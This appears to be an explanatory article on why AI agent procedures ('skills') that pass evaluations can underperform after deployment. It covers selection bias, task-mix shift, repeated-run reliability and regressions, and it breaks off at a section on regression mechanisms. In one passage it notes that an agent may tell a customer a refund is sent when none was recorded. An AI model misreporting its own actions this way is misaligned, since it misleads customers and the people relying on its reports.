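# Why agent procedures that pass evaluation can fail after deployment

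## What an agent procedure is and what passing an evaluation shows

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write software, search records, answer customers and move money. An agent gets much of its guidance for a particular job from an agent procedure, a reusable set of instructions, often with some code, for doing one kind of task. Developers usually test a procedure before releasing it, but some procedures pass and then perform badly after deployment. The causes lie partly in the test and partly in differences between the test and real use, which involves real customers, live tools and real money.

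### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest: it supplies the model's context (the text the model reads before each response), its tools, its permissions and its stopping rules. The harness passes the model a request, the model names an action, the harness carries the action out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, counts four necessary parts: that loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that works even when the model ignores its instructions. Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. (Testers also use the word for the software that runs a test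 suite and adds up the grades. That is an evaluation harness, a different thing.)

Written procedures are one component of the agent harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes eight components and separates written guidance from permission rules. This separation matters because a model may read guidance and still fail to follow it, so a rule that must hold needs a check that does not depend on the model's choices.

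### What a procedure contains

Most papers call an agent procedure a skill. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest definition. It says a skill has four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that sets the next action, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which an agent or another program can call it. The agent needs the first part to determine when to use the skill, and the caller needs the third to determine when to resume. The policy may be plain English, code, a trained controller or a mixture.

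The same definition distinguishes a skill from a tool, a plan, memory and a prompt template. A tool, such as a web search, performs a single operation and involves no decisions. A plan is used for one session and then discarded. Memory usually means a record of what happened, while a skill records how to act. A prompt template is a fixed piece of text with no rule for when to start or stop, though a skill may contain one.

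In practice a procedure is usually a folder. Take an online shop that wants an agent to issue customer refunds. The agent can query an order database and can call a billing tool that sends money back to a card. The shop's refund procedure holds:

- a name and a short description: "Issues refunds for customer orders. Use when a customer asks for money back."
- a main file of instructions: confirm the customer's identity, find the order, check it against the returns policy, work out the amount, ask a supervisor about anything over $100, call the billing tool, send a confirmation
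- a second file on partial refunds, for orders where the customer keeps some of the goods
- a short script that computes the refundable amount from the price, the discounts and any earlier refund

These parts reach the model at different times. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the order for the folder format that the company published as an open standard in December 2025. At startup, the name and description of every installed procedure go into the system prompt, the text that precedes any request. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund, the model matches the message to the description. The agent then opens the main file, and the refund instructions enter the context for the first time. The file on partial refunds stays on disk unless the order requires it. If the instructions call for the script, the agent runs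 it and gets back a number, but the code doesn't enter the context. Loading the parts in stages saves tokens (fragments of words). Anthropic's documentation, *Agent Skills*, puts a description at about 100 tokens and a main file at under 5,000, so an agent can have many procedures installed and load the full instructions only for the ones it uses.

The staging also creates several places where things can go wrong. If the description doesn't mention exchanges or cancelled orders, the agent may never open the procedure for them, however good its instructions are. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) points out that the description stays in the system prompt at every step, so installing a refund procedure changes what the model reads during tasks that have nothing to do with refunds. If a script returns a wrong amount, its code isn't in the context for the model to check. Once the main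 file is open, it can affect much more than the step it describes, including planning, tool use, testing and the decision to stop (*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, 2026).

The $100 rule in the main file involves a distinction between authorisation and permission. Authorisation is what the shop has allowed the agent to do, which is to refund up to $100 alone and more with a supervisor's approval. Permission is what the agent's credentials technically let it do, and the billing credential may well allow refunds of any amount. If it does, the written rule in the main file is the only safeguard against the agent mistakenly refunding $4,000.

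### What an evaluation holds fixed

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) argues that developers should run a skill, such as the refund procedure, with a live agent rather than only read it, because a skill is something an agent executes. An evaluation does this on a set of test cases, called the evaluation set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a case a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The guide sketches a grader for a refund task much like the shop's. It checks that the support ticket ends up resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, that the amount did not exceed 100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A second language model scores the tone.

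Every such test holds a good deal constant, much of it without anyone deciding to. The figures for the shop are invented.

| What the test fixes | In the refund evaluation | How use can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 past refund requests | Customers ask for things no case covers |
| Procedure | One version of the folder, script included | Someone edits a file after release |
| Tools | One version of the billing tool and the database interface | The vendor renames a field |
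| Data | A copy of the order database from a single day | Prices, orders and the returns policy move on |
| Model and harness | One model version, one set of harness settings | The provider retires the model |
| Permissions | A test credential that moves no real money | A live credential with another limit, or none |
| Grader | The checks above | Customers and accountants apply their own |
| Number of runs | Three per case, each from a clean copy | One per customer |

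Gertler and colleagues argue that a score belongs to a model in a particular harness, and a report of the score should name both. The same skill folder can run in different environments even among one company's products. According to Anthropic, a skill that runs through its API has no network access and cannot install software packages, while in Claude Code the same skill has the network access of any other program on the user's computer. Custom skills also do not sync between products, so two versions can come to differ without anyone intending it.

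The number of runs matters because a model does not respond identically each time. Suppose the agent succeeds in 75% of independent runs on a case. The chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A developer could report any of these three figures. For refunds, each customer gets one run and nobody picks the best of three, so 75% is the relevant figure for a single customer. The 42% figure is relevant to a shop that needs three refunds in a row to go right.

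A run leaves a trace, which records the inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs, along with the versions in use. Many descriptions of a trace omit the versions, but without them an investigator cannot tell which version of the billing tool the agent called. The investigator also has to compare the trace with the state of the world after the run, because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" when the billing system recorded no refund.

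### The score, the true rate and the rate in use

A pass, then, is an estimate made under the conditions in the table. Three quantities help to say what it is an estimate of.

S is the measured score. If the grader passes 564 of the shop's 600 runs, S = 0.94.

T is the true success rate on fresh cases under test conditions. In the refund example, it is the share of runs that a judge who never errs would mark as successful if the agent handled an unlimited number of new requests from the same source as the first 200. The tools, data, model and permissions would stay the same.

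D is the success rate in deployment, on customers' real requests and under real conditions, judged with the same perfect accuracy.

The shop sees S and cares about D. The difference between them splits in two:

S − D = (S − T) + (T − D)

Suppose T is 0.88 and D is 0.79. In deployment, the procedure falls 15 points short of its test score of 0.94. Six of those points are there because the test overstated how well the procedure performs under test conditions. The other nine are a real drop in performance between test conditions and deployment.

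The split holds for any value of T, because T cancels, so it explains nothing until someone estimates T. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) similarly divides the change in an image classifier's error between an old test set and a new one into a part due to adapting the classifier to the old test, a part due to a difference between the two sources of images, and a remainder due to random variation in the new sample. The paper also notes that the first two parts are hard to tell apart for a single classifier. Likewise, the shop cannot tell from 0.94 and 0.79 alone whether to repair its test or inspect the billing tool. To estimate T, it needs a held-out set of cases that nobody used to write, tune or choose the procedure, run under the original test conditions and graded with more care than usual.

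*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes S from T in statistical terms. The report, which announces a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. A shop that reports 94% on 200 requests has measured the first kind of accuracy, but most readers will take the figure for the second.

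Several causes can make S differ from T. Contamination, the exposure of the model, the procedure or the running agent to test questions or answers, raises S without raising T. For example, if an earlier run leaves a log of correct refund amounts in the test database, the next run can copy them. Selection bias arises when developers write a dozen versions of the procedure, keep the one that scores best and report its score, which is probably partly due to luck. Grading errors can raise S, as when a lenient grader passes a refund sent to the wrong card, or lower it, as when a rigid grader fails a correct refund because the agent took eleven turns. Chance also affects S, but for a single version chosen in advance it is as likely to lower S as to raise it.

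T − D covers what changes between test and use. The mix of tasks may change, as when a holiday sale brings many partial refunds, which were rare among the test cases. There may also be drift, a change after the evaluation in the tools, data, services or model the procedure relies on. Even a renamed field in the billing tool counts. The agent's authority may differ too. A procedure that looked safe with a credential capped at $100 may no longer look safe without the cap, and one that worked with broad access may stall without it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) notes that deployed systems meet unfamiliar cases and phrasing, and that an average over the test set does not directly predict how they will do on either.

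The share of T − D assigned to each cause can depend on the order in which one considers the causes. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) write the gap between a medical test and medical use as a sum, with one term for each assumption that fails, and warn that the terms depend on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. The same can happen with the shop's nine-point gap. Suppose the new billing tool mishandles partial refunds. The success rate is 0.88 with the old mix of requests and the old tool, 0.86 with only the new mix, 0.87 with only the new tool, and 0.79 with both. If the mix changes first, it accounts for two points and the tool for seven, but if the tool changes first, it accounts for one point and the mix for eight. Neither answer is wrong, because six of the nine points are lost only when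 the new mix and the new tool are combined.

Raman and colleagues add that better test cases cannot check some assumptions, because those assumptions concern what people do with a system's output. If the agent recommends a $300 refund and a supervisor decides whether to issue it, the result depends on how supervisors treat recommendations, which the shop can learn only by watching them.

The two terms can also cancel. A harsh grader may lower S to 0.85 when the true rate under test conditions is 0.90, and drift may then lower D to 0.85 as well. S then matches D exactly, even though both the grader and the billing tool need attention.

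A gap of zero also doesn't mean that a procedure is safe to use, because S and D are both averages. A slice is a subset of tasks that share a feature, and a severe slice is one where a failure does far more harm than usual. Severe slices are often rare. Suppose five refund requests in every thousand exceed $5,000, and the agent pays all five without asking a supervisor but handles everything else correctly. Its success rate is 99.5% in both the test and use, yet those five payments may cost the shop more than a hundred small mistakes would. A representative set of 200 cases would contain one such request on average, and quite possibly none. Statistical theory gives formulas for this problem and for selection bias.

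Such theory can establish how large an overstatement to expect under stated assumptions, but not whether a given test meets them. Controlled experiments can show that a particular change causes failures, especially with a matched control, a copy of the test environment that differs only in the suspected cause. They cannot show how often the change happens outside the laboratory. Audits of test sets and traces can count leaked answers and wrong grades in the tests they cover. Surveys and field studies come closest to measuring D, but several things usually change at once in real use, and Anthropic notes that monitoring live systems lacks a ground truth for grading, so even D is an estimate. An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes trace it step by step, but it cannot give a rate, because nobody writes reports on the runs that went well. Tests of remedies show whether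 rollback, a return to an earlier version, brings back the old behaviour, and whether turning a failure into a permanent test case stops it from returning. A remedy that works is some evidence about the cause, but weaker than it looks, since a rollback may also undo changes that nobody suspected.

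## What statistical theory predicts about test scores

Suppose the shop writes four versions of its refund procedure, tests all four and releases the one with the highest score. Even if no answers leak and the grader makes no mistakes, that score is probably too high because of selection bias. Probability theory gives the expected overstatement.

### Choosing the best of several versions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions, but the formula works equally well for versions a person writes.

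Each version has a true success rate, and these rates have standard deviation s. The test adds an error with standard deviation e to each rate. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true rates, the variances add, so the measured scores have standard deviation σ, where σ² = s² + e².

For K draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is a known number, κ. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. The highest of K measured scores is therefore expected to lie σκ above the average.

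Only part of that lead is real. True differences account for a share h² = s²/σ² of the variance in the measured scores, and under a normal distribution the same share of the winner's measured lead is real on average. (The symbol comes from animal breeding, where h² predicts how much of the parents' advantage the offspring will have.) The winner's true lead is h²σκ, and the rest is overstatement:

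expected overstatement = σκ − h²σκ = (1 − h²)σκ

This example uses four versions, with s = 2 points and an error variance of 0.06 per case. A procedure with a 94% success rate has about that variance when it runs once on each case, since 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.056. Dividing 0.06 by the number of cases gives e².

| In percentage points, except h² | 16 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error, e | 6.1 | 2.4 |
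| Spread of measured scores, σ | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Real share of the lead, h² | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Winner's measured lead, σκ | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Winner's true lead, h²σκ | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Expected overstatement | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The shop is still right to release the top scorer, because its true lead is positive on average. But the shop should not quote the winning score as an estimate of how well the procedure works.

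The name "optimizer's curse" seems to come from a 2006 paper on business decisions by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not assume normal distributions or independent errors. The proof compares the top scorer with the version that is truly best. The top scorer's measured score is at least as high, and its true rate is no higher, so the test overstates the top scorer by at least as much as it overstates the truly best version. The truly best version is not chosen by its score, so if the test is right on average for every version, its overstatement averages zero. The top scorer's overstatement must therefore average zero or more.

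The bias shrinks as the versions' true values move further apart, though less quickly than the 2006 paper reported. With three versions of equal true value, the expected overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations of the measurement error. With their true values spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave this second figure as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction revised it after a reader found a mistake in the simulation.

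The exact formula, unlike the proof, depends on several assumptions:

- The scores follow a normal distribution. With 16 cases this is rough, because scores move in steps of 6.25 points and cannot pass 100%. For four identical versions that each succeed 94% of the time, the exact overstatement is about 5 points, while the formula gives about 6.
- The errors are independent. If all four versions run on the same cases, an easy set of cases raises every score together. Hu and Tang treat this shared error separately, since it does not affect which version wins, and e then includes only the error that differs between versions.
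- The cases are fresh, like those in a held-out set. If the shop studies the failures, rewrites the procedure and tests it again on the same 16 cases, the shared error may no longer average zero.
- The shop always keeps the top scorer. Suppose instead that it tries a single rewrite and keeps it only if the score goes up. With K = 1 the formula predicts no bias, but the rule lets through mostly lucky rewrites. Hu and Tang work out the case of a rewrite that is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error. When such a rewrite passes, the test has overstated its gain by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

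In Hu and Tang's experiments, the average overstatement in the first round of choices was close to the model's prediction, though the prediction was off by several points in some settings.

The simplest remedy is to run the winner again on a held-out set, where its score is right on average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winner's score from the average performance on new tasks that a company would get if it repeated its whole routine of writing, testing and choosing procedures. That average may matter more to a company with many procedures. The paper's method freezes a shortlist and splits a separate pool of cases many times, each time choosing a procedure on one part and scoring it on the other.

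Fresh cases do not help if the scores come from a biased model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decision rules whose results cannot be observed and are instead predicted with a statistical model. They simulated a programme that places refugees in cities, in which no placement rule could beat random placement. The usual evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. They also show that using separate data for choosing and evaluating a rule does not reliably prevent such false gains. A shop that uses a language model as its grader runs a similar risk. If the grader overrates polite replies, choosing by score favours polite versions, and the same grader will overrate them on the held-out set too.

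### Task mix and the cost of failures

Zhang and colleagues also assume that future tasks resemble the test cases. When they don't, the success rate can fall even though the procedure handles each kind of task as well as before, because the rate is an average weighted by each kind's share of the requests.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of refunds up to $100 and on 60% of larger ones, for which it should ask a supervisor. Larger refunds make up 5% of the test cases, but 20% of real requests after the shop starts selling furniture.

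Test: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961

Use: 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.904

The success rate falls by 5.7 points, although the procedure, the model and the billing tool have not changed. The drop equals the change in the slice's share (15 points) times the difference between the two success rates (38 points). If the agent handles a slice about as well as everything else, that slice can grow a lot with little effect on the average.

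Costs change much more. Say a failed ordinary refund costs the shop $5 in staff time and a failed large one costs $500. The expected loss per request is then:

Test: 0.95 × 0.02 × $5 + 0.05 × 0.40 × $500 = $10.10

Use: 0.80 × 0.02 × $5 + 0.20 × 0.40 × $500 = $40.08

The success rate drops by less than six points, while losses rise fourfold. Large refunds account for nearly all of the money lost, and ordinary failures cost 8 cents per request after the change.

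An average success rate can also lead the shop to release the wrong version. Suppose version A raises success on ordinary refunds from 98% to 99.5% and does nothing for large ones, while version B raises success on large refunds from 60% to 80% and does nothing for ordinary ones. On the test mix, A scores 97.5% and B scores 97.1%. But A reduces the expected loss only from $10.10 to $10.02, while B reduces it to $5.10. B is cheaper whenever a severe failure costs more than about 1.4 times as much as an ordinary one, so the shop can choose B without knowing the precise cost of a severe failure.

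If the shop knows the success rate in each slice, it can recalculate the average for any new mix. But it may have tested very few large refunds. If they make up 5% of a 200-case test set, there are only ten. If the agent succeeds on six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on large refunds runs from about 26% to 88%. The overall success rate at the new mix could then be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, assuming the agent still succeeds on 98% of ordinary refunds.

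### How little a clean result proves

A test with no failures in a severe slice looks reassuring, but its value depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, the bound is 13.9%, so an agent that mishandles one large refund in seven would still pass a test of 20 large refunds about 5% of the time. For 300 runs, the bound is 1.0%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives 15% and 1%.

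In the furniture shop, where large refunds are a fifth of all requests, 20 clean runs are compatible with a loss of almost $14 per request from large refunds alone. With 300 clean runs, that loss falls to about $1 per request.

If large refunds make up 5% of requests, collecting 300 of them at random would take about 6,000 cases. For a slice that makes up 0.5% of requests, it would take 60,000. It is more practical to write many test cases specifically for the severe slice, report its failure rate separately, and weight that rate by the slice's real share of requests when calculating the overall average.

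The bound is too low if the runs are not independent. The shop might test 100 large refunds three times each and count 300 runs. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given case, the second and third runs add no information, and the correct bound is the one for 100 runs, about 3%. Choosing among versions also makes a clean score weaker evidence. A version with a failure rate of 13.9% has a 5% chance (0.861²⁰) of passing all 20 runs, but if the shop tests four such versions, the chance that at least one passes every run is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance that a trial release to a few customers misses a fault is calculated the same way as the 5% figure.

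### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row if the runs are independent and its chance of success stays the same. Researchers write pass^k for success on all k runs and pass@k for success on at least one. Evaluators usually calculate these for each task and then average over tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also starts from per-task results, from ten runs on each of 500 tasks.

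When tasks differ in difficulty, raising an agent's average success rate to the power k underestimates how often it will succeed on all k runs of the same task. For example, two agents might both succeed on 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task is 0.9^8, or 43%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so it succeeds on all eight runs for 90% of tasks, although the formula still gives 43%.

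The formula does hold for eight different customers whose requests come independently at random from the same mix. Each request has a 90% chance of success with either agent, so the chance that all eight succeed is 43%. The first agent can fail on any customer's request, while the second always fails on the same kinds of request, so a customer who retries one of those will fail again.

Real agents lie between these two extremes. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a result from τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark that introduced pass^k. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries at retail tasks and on all eight tries for 25% of tasks, whereas the power formula predicts 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a much wider gap. They built 507 business tasks, including refunds, with simulated customers and working databases.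 They ran each task 20 times with each model and checked the databases afterwards. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and on all 20 tries for 47.5% of tasks, whereas the formula predicts 0.03%.

Those two figures also imply that all of Claude Opus 5's failures were on slightly more than half the tasks, where it succeeded only about 36% of the time. A developer could learn a good deal from what those tasks have in common. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, failed on a larger share of the tasks. It succeeded on 51.7% of single tries, and it solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% on all 20 tries. Because it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on nearly four fifths of the tasks, a single run per task would be little help in identifying which ones it can be trusted with.

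Failures can also be concentrated in one subset of tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents three times on each of its analytical tasks, which it sorts into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". In the "divert" tier, 11 of the 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tier's tasks.

A model with a near-perfect score can be inconsistent too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is expected, because four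 independent tries that are each 97% likely to succeed will all succeed only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so here too the failures were far from evenly spread.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore has more than the usual share of questions that models get wrong, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. The exam also uses single questions without tools, whereas an agent issuing a refund has to get several steps right and depends on the billing tool as well as the model.

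### What theory cannot supply

The formulas depend on the true spread s, which is hard to measure because the shop sees only scores that already include error. The shop can estimate s² by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured scores, but with four versions the result is very uncertain. It also can't safely borrow a value, because in Hu and Tang's experiments on classification and school mathematics, s ranged from 0.6 to 9.5 points depending on the model and the task. With four versions, 16 cases and an error variance of 0.06 per case, the expected overstatement is 6.3 points if s is 0.6 and 3.4 points if s is 9.5. With 100 cases, it is 2.5 and 0.6 points. Adding cases reduces the overstatement at either end of the range, so the shop has reason to add them even without knowing s well. Correcting a particular winning score is harder, because the right correction depends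 directly on s.

The shop needs records of real requests to estimate the deployment mix, and these do not exist before release. It can use records from human staff instead, but customers may ask an agent for things they would not ask a person, and the mix may change again with the next product line. The shop can calculate the success rate and expected loss for several plausible mixes and check whether any of them would change its decision.

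The shop can look up some costs, such as the staff time a failed refund takes, but it has to decide how much a lost customer matters. Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $500. A large retailer might accept that, but a small shop that could not survive the $50,000 loss should set a separate limit on its probability.

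## Experiments that compare versions of a procedure

A shop choosing the best of four refund procedures can judge them only by their test scores. Researchers can set aside hundreds of extra cases to check how good the chosen version is. They can also hold the model, tools and data fixed, so the procedure is the only thing they deliberately change.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran this kind of experiment on loops in which a language model improves its own instructions. Each loop starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model reads the current instruction and four cases it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. The loop runs for 20 rounds and, like most such systems, uses the same selection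 set in every round.

The main runs used two small models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The three tasks, each with 600 held-out cases, were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (the TREC dataset), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests in writing before its first run. This mattered because earlier exploratory runs had suggested that the loops made the model substantially worse on Banking77, and that result did not replicate.

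The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out cases when the selection set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. On Banking77, loops with 16 selection cases raised scores on those cases by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

With 16 cases, the overstatement grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points from round 11 onwards. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out cases, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites written after the first round improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. A loop that keeps testing such rewrites on 16 cases will sometimes accept one that scored well by luck.

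A larger selection set gave more accurate scores but did not always give better instructions. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 cases raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference to the real gain.

To test whether weak models and poor starting instructions explained these results, Hu and Tang repeated the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a starting instruction that was already competent. They also tested two published programs for improving instructions. GEPA uses a model to analyze failures and propose changes, while MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions first, then searches among them. The table gives average gains over the starting instruction, in percentage points.

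| Method and task | Measured gain, 16 cases | Held-out gain, 16 cases | Measured gain, 256 cases | Held-out gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
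| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The loop figures are exploratory, since Hu and Tang added the second half of those runs after seeing the first. Still, the overstatement is larger with 16 cases than with 256 in every row.

GEPA found equally good instructions with either selection set. Scoring a candidate on the small set takes fewer runs, so GEPA could try many more candidates within the same budget, which seems to have made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2, by contrast, had almost the same pool of instructions to choose from in both conditions, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. It can therefore be sensible to search with a small selection set, even though its scores are a poor measure of the resulting improvement.

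None of these tasks involved an agent. The model gave one answer to each question, and a fixed rule marked it right or wrong. An agent that issues refunds takes many steps and may take different ones each time, which adds noise to the scores. Under the selection formula from statistical theory, this noise leads to a larger overstatement if the true differences between versions stay the same.

### Stricter acceptance rules and a final check

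If loops accept rewrites that score better by chance, an obvious remedy is a stricter acceptance rule. Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules with 16 selection cases and compared each with the ordinary rule of keeping any improvement.

The first was a standard significance test. With so few cases, a rewrite must fix at least five wrong answers to pass, and more if it spoils any right ones. The test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, while the ordinary rule accepted 69. It avoided harmful changes but missed most of the improvement on TREC, ending 7 and 12 points behind the ordinary rule for the two models.

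The second rule chose the best rewrite on half of the selection cases and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind the ordinary rule on average. The third rule used a pilot study to estimate how good rewrites usually are, then discounted each new score accordingly. It ended 2.1 points behind on average. These results give no reason to adopt either rule, but neither difference was statistically significant, so they don't prove that the rules do harm.

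The third rule had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh cases, beating the ordinary rule by 0.77 points per decision, mainly by accepting far fewer rewrites. The difference may arise because the ordinary rule becomes stricter in effect when a loop reuses its cases. Once an instruction has won partly by luck, its score on those cases is hard to beat. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation but do not separate it from other possible causes.

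Drawing new selection cases every round would remove the hidden threshold. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the loops accepted twice as many rewrites but ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Each side of the comparison had only three runs.

Leaving the loop alone and checking its result afterwards did work. Hu and Tang used 64 cases that the loop had never used for selection to score both the first instruction and the one in force after 19 rounds. Across 151 runs with 16 selection cases, the loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. The check removed that bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop uses to score candidates.

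An error of 5.7 points is still large compared with the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. For the refund procedure, 64 unused requests would be enough to show that a claimed 20-point improvement was not real, but confirming an improvement of two or three points would take several hundred.

A more elaborate correction is SIREN, a repeated-split method from Zhang and colleagues. In their experiments, it splits a separate pool of cases in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the versions on the frozen shortlist, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the other half to measure how well the weighted mixture performs. It then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the cases, without repeating the search.

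Its confidence intervals rest on several assumptions:

- The search is over and the shortlist is fixed. The intervals do not cover what a second search might have found.
- The search did not use the cases in the pool, and those cases are independent draws from the same source as future tasks.
- The pool is large enough for the approximations to hold.
- The weights change smoothly with the scores. Simply picking the top scorer breaks this assumption when two versions nearly tie. In a simulation with near ties, intervals based on picking the top scorer covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for smooth weights.

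Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 models. The winner's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture. Their weighting gives a version that scores 40% only about 5% more weight than one that scores 35%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist, which the best version ought to beat.

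When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the difference almost disappeared. The winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 comparisons. The winner's score came from cases that the search had not used, which probably explains its accuracy. A team that plans to release a single version can run it on held-out cases, as Hu and Tang did, and does not need SIREN's mixture.

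### Counting gains and regressions separately

Even a reliable average can hide how a procedure affects individual tasks. Tank and Nama studied this by having working agents do the same tasks with and without procedures. They used 94 questions about US Treasury documents from the OfficeQA-Pro benchmark and 392 spreadsheet tasks from SpreadsheetBench.

The experiment used three pairs of harness and model: OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pair ran every task four times, once with no procedures and once with each of three libraries of procedures. In total, there were 5,832 runs and 18 comparisons between a library and no library.

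Each comparison sorts the tasks into four groups. These are the counts for OpenCode on SpreadsheetBench with a library written by OpenAI's skill-writing tool:

| | Succeeds with the library | Fails with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without it | 207 (retained) | 41 (regressions) |
| Failed without it | 45 (gains) | 99 (residual failures) |

The success rate rose only from 63.3% to 64.3% with the library, but 86 tasks came out differently, including 41 that went from success to failure. If the shop's staff had learned to rely on the agent for some of those 41 tasks, a one-point average improvement would matter little to them.

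The 18 comparisons produced 553 gains and 324 regressions in total, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library broke at least two tasks in every comparison. Counting regressions can also change which library looks best. For Claude Code on the Treasury questions, one library gained 12 tasks and broke 7, for a net gain of 5, while another gained only 10 but broke 2, for a net gain of 8.

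All 18 net effects were positive, but most were small. With 18 comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance, so Tank and Nama applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold for each. Only three net effects remained significant, all for Claude Code on SpreadsheetBench, where the libraries raised the success rate by 11 to 12 points. Each group of three libraries was compared with the same single run without procedures, so if that run scored low by chance, all three would look helpful. The 18 positive results are therefore weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be.

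### How a procedure might break a task

Tank and Nama read the traces of the 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and proposed three mechanisms.

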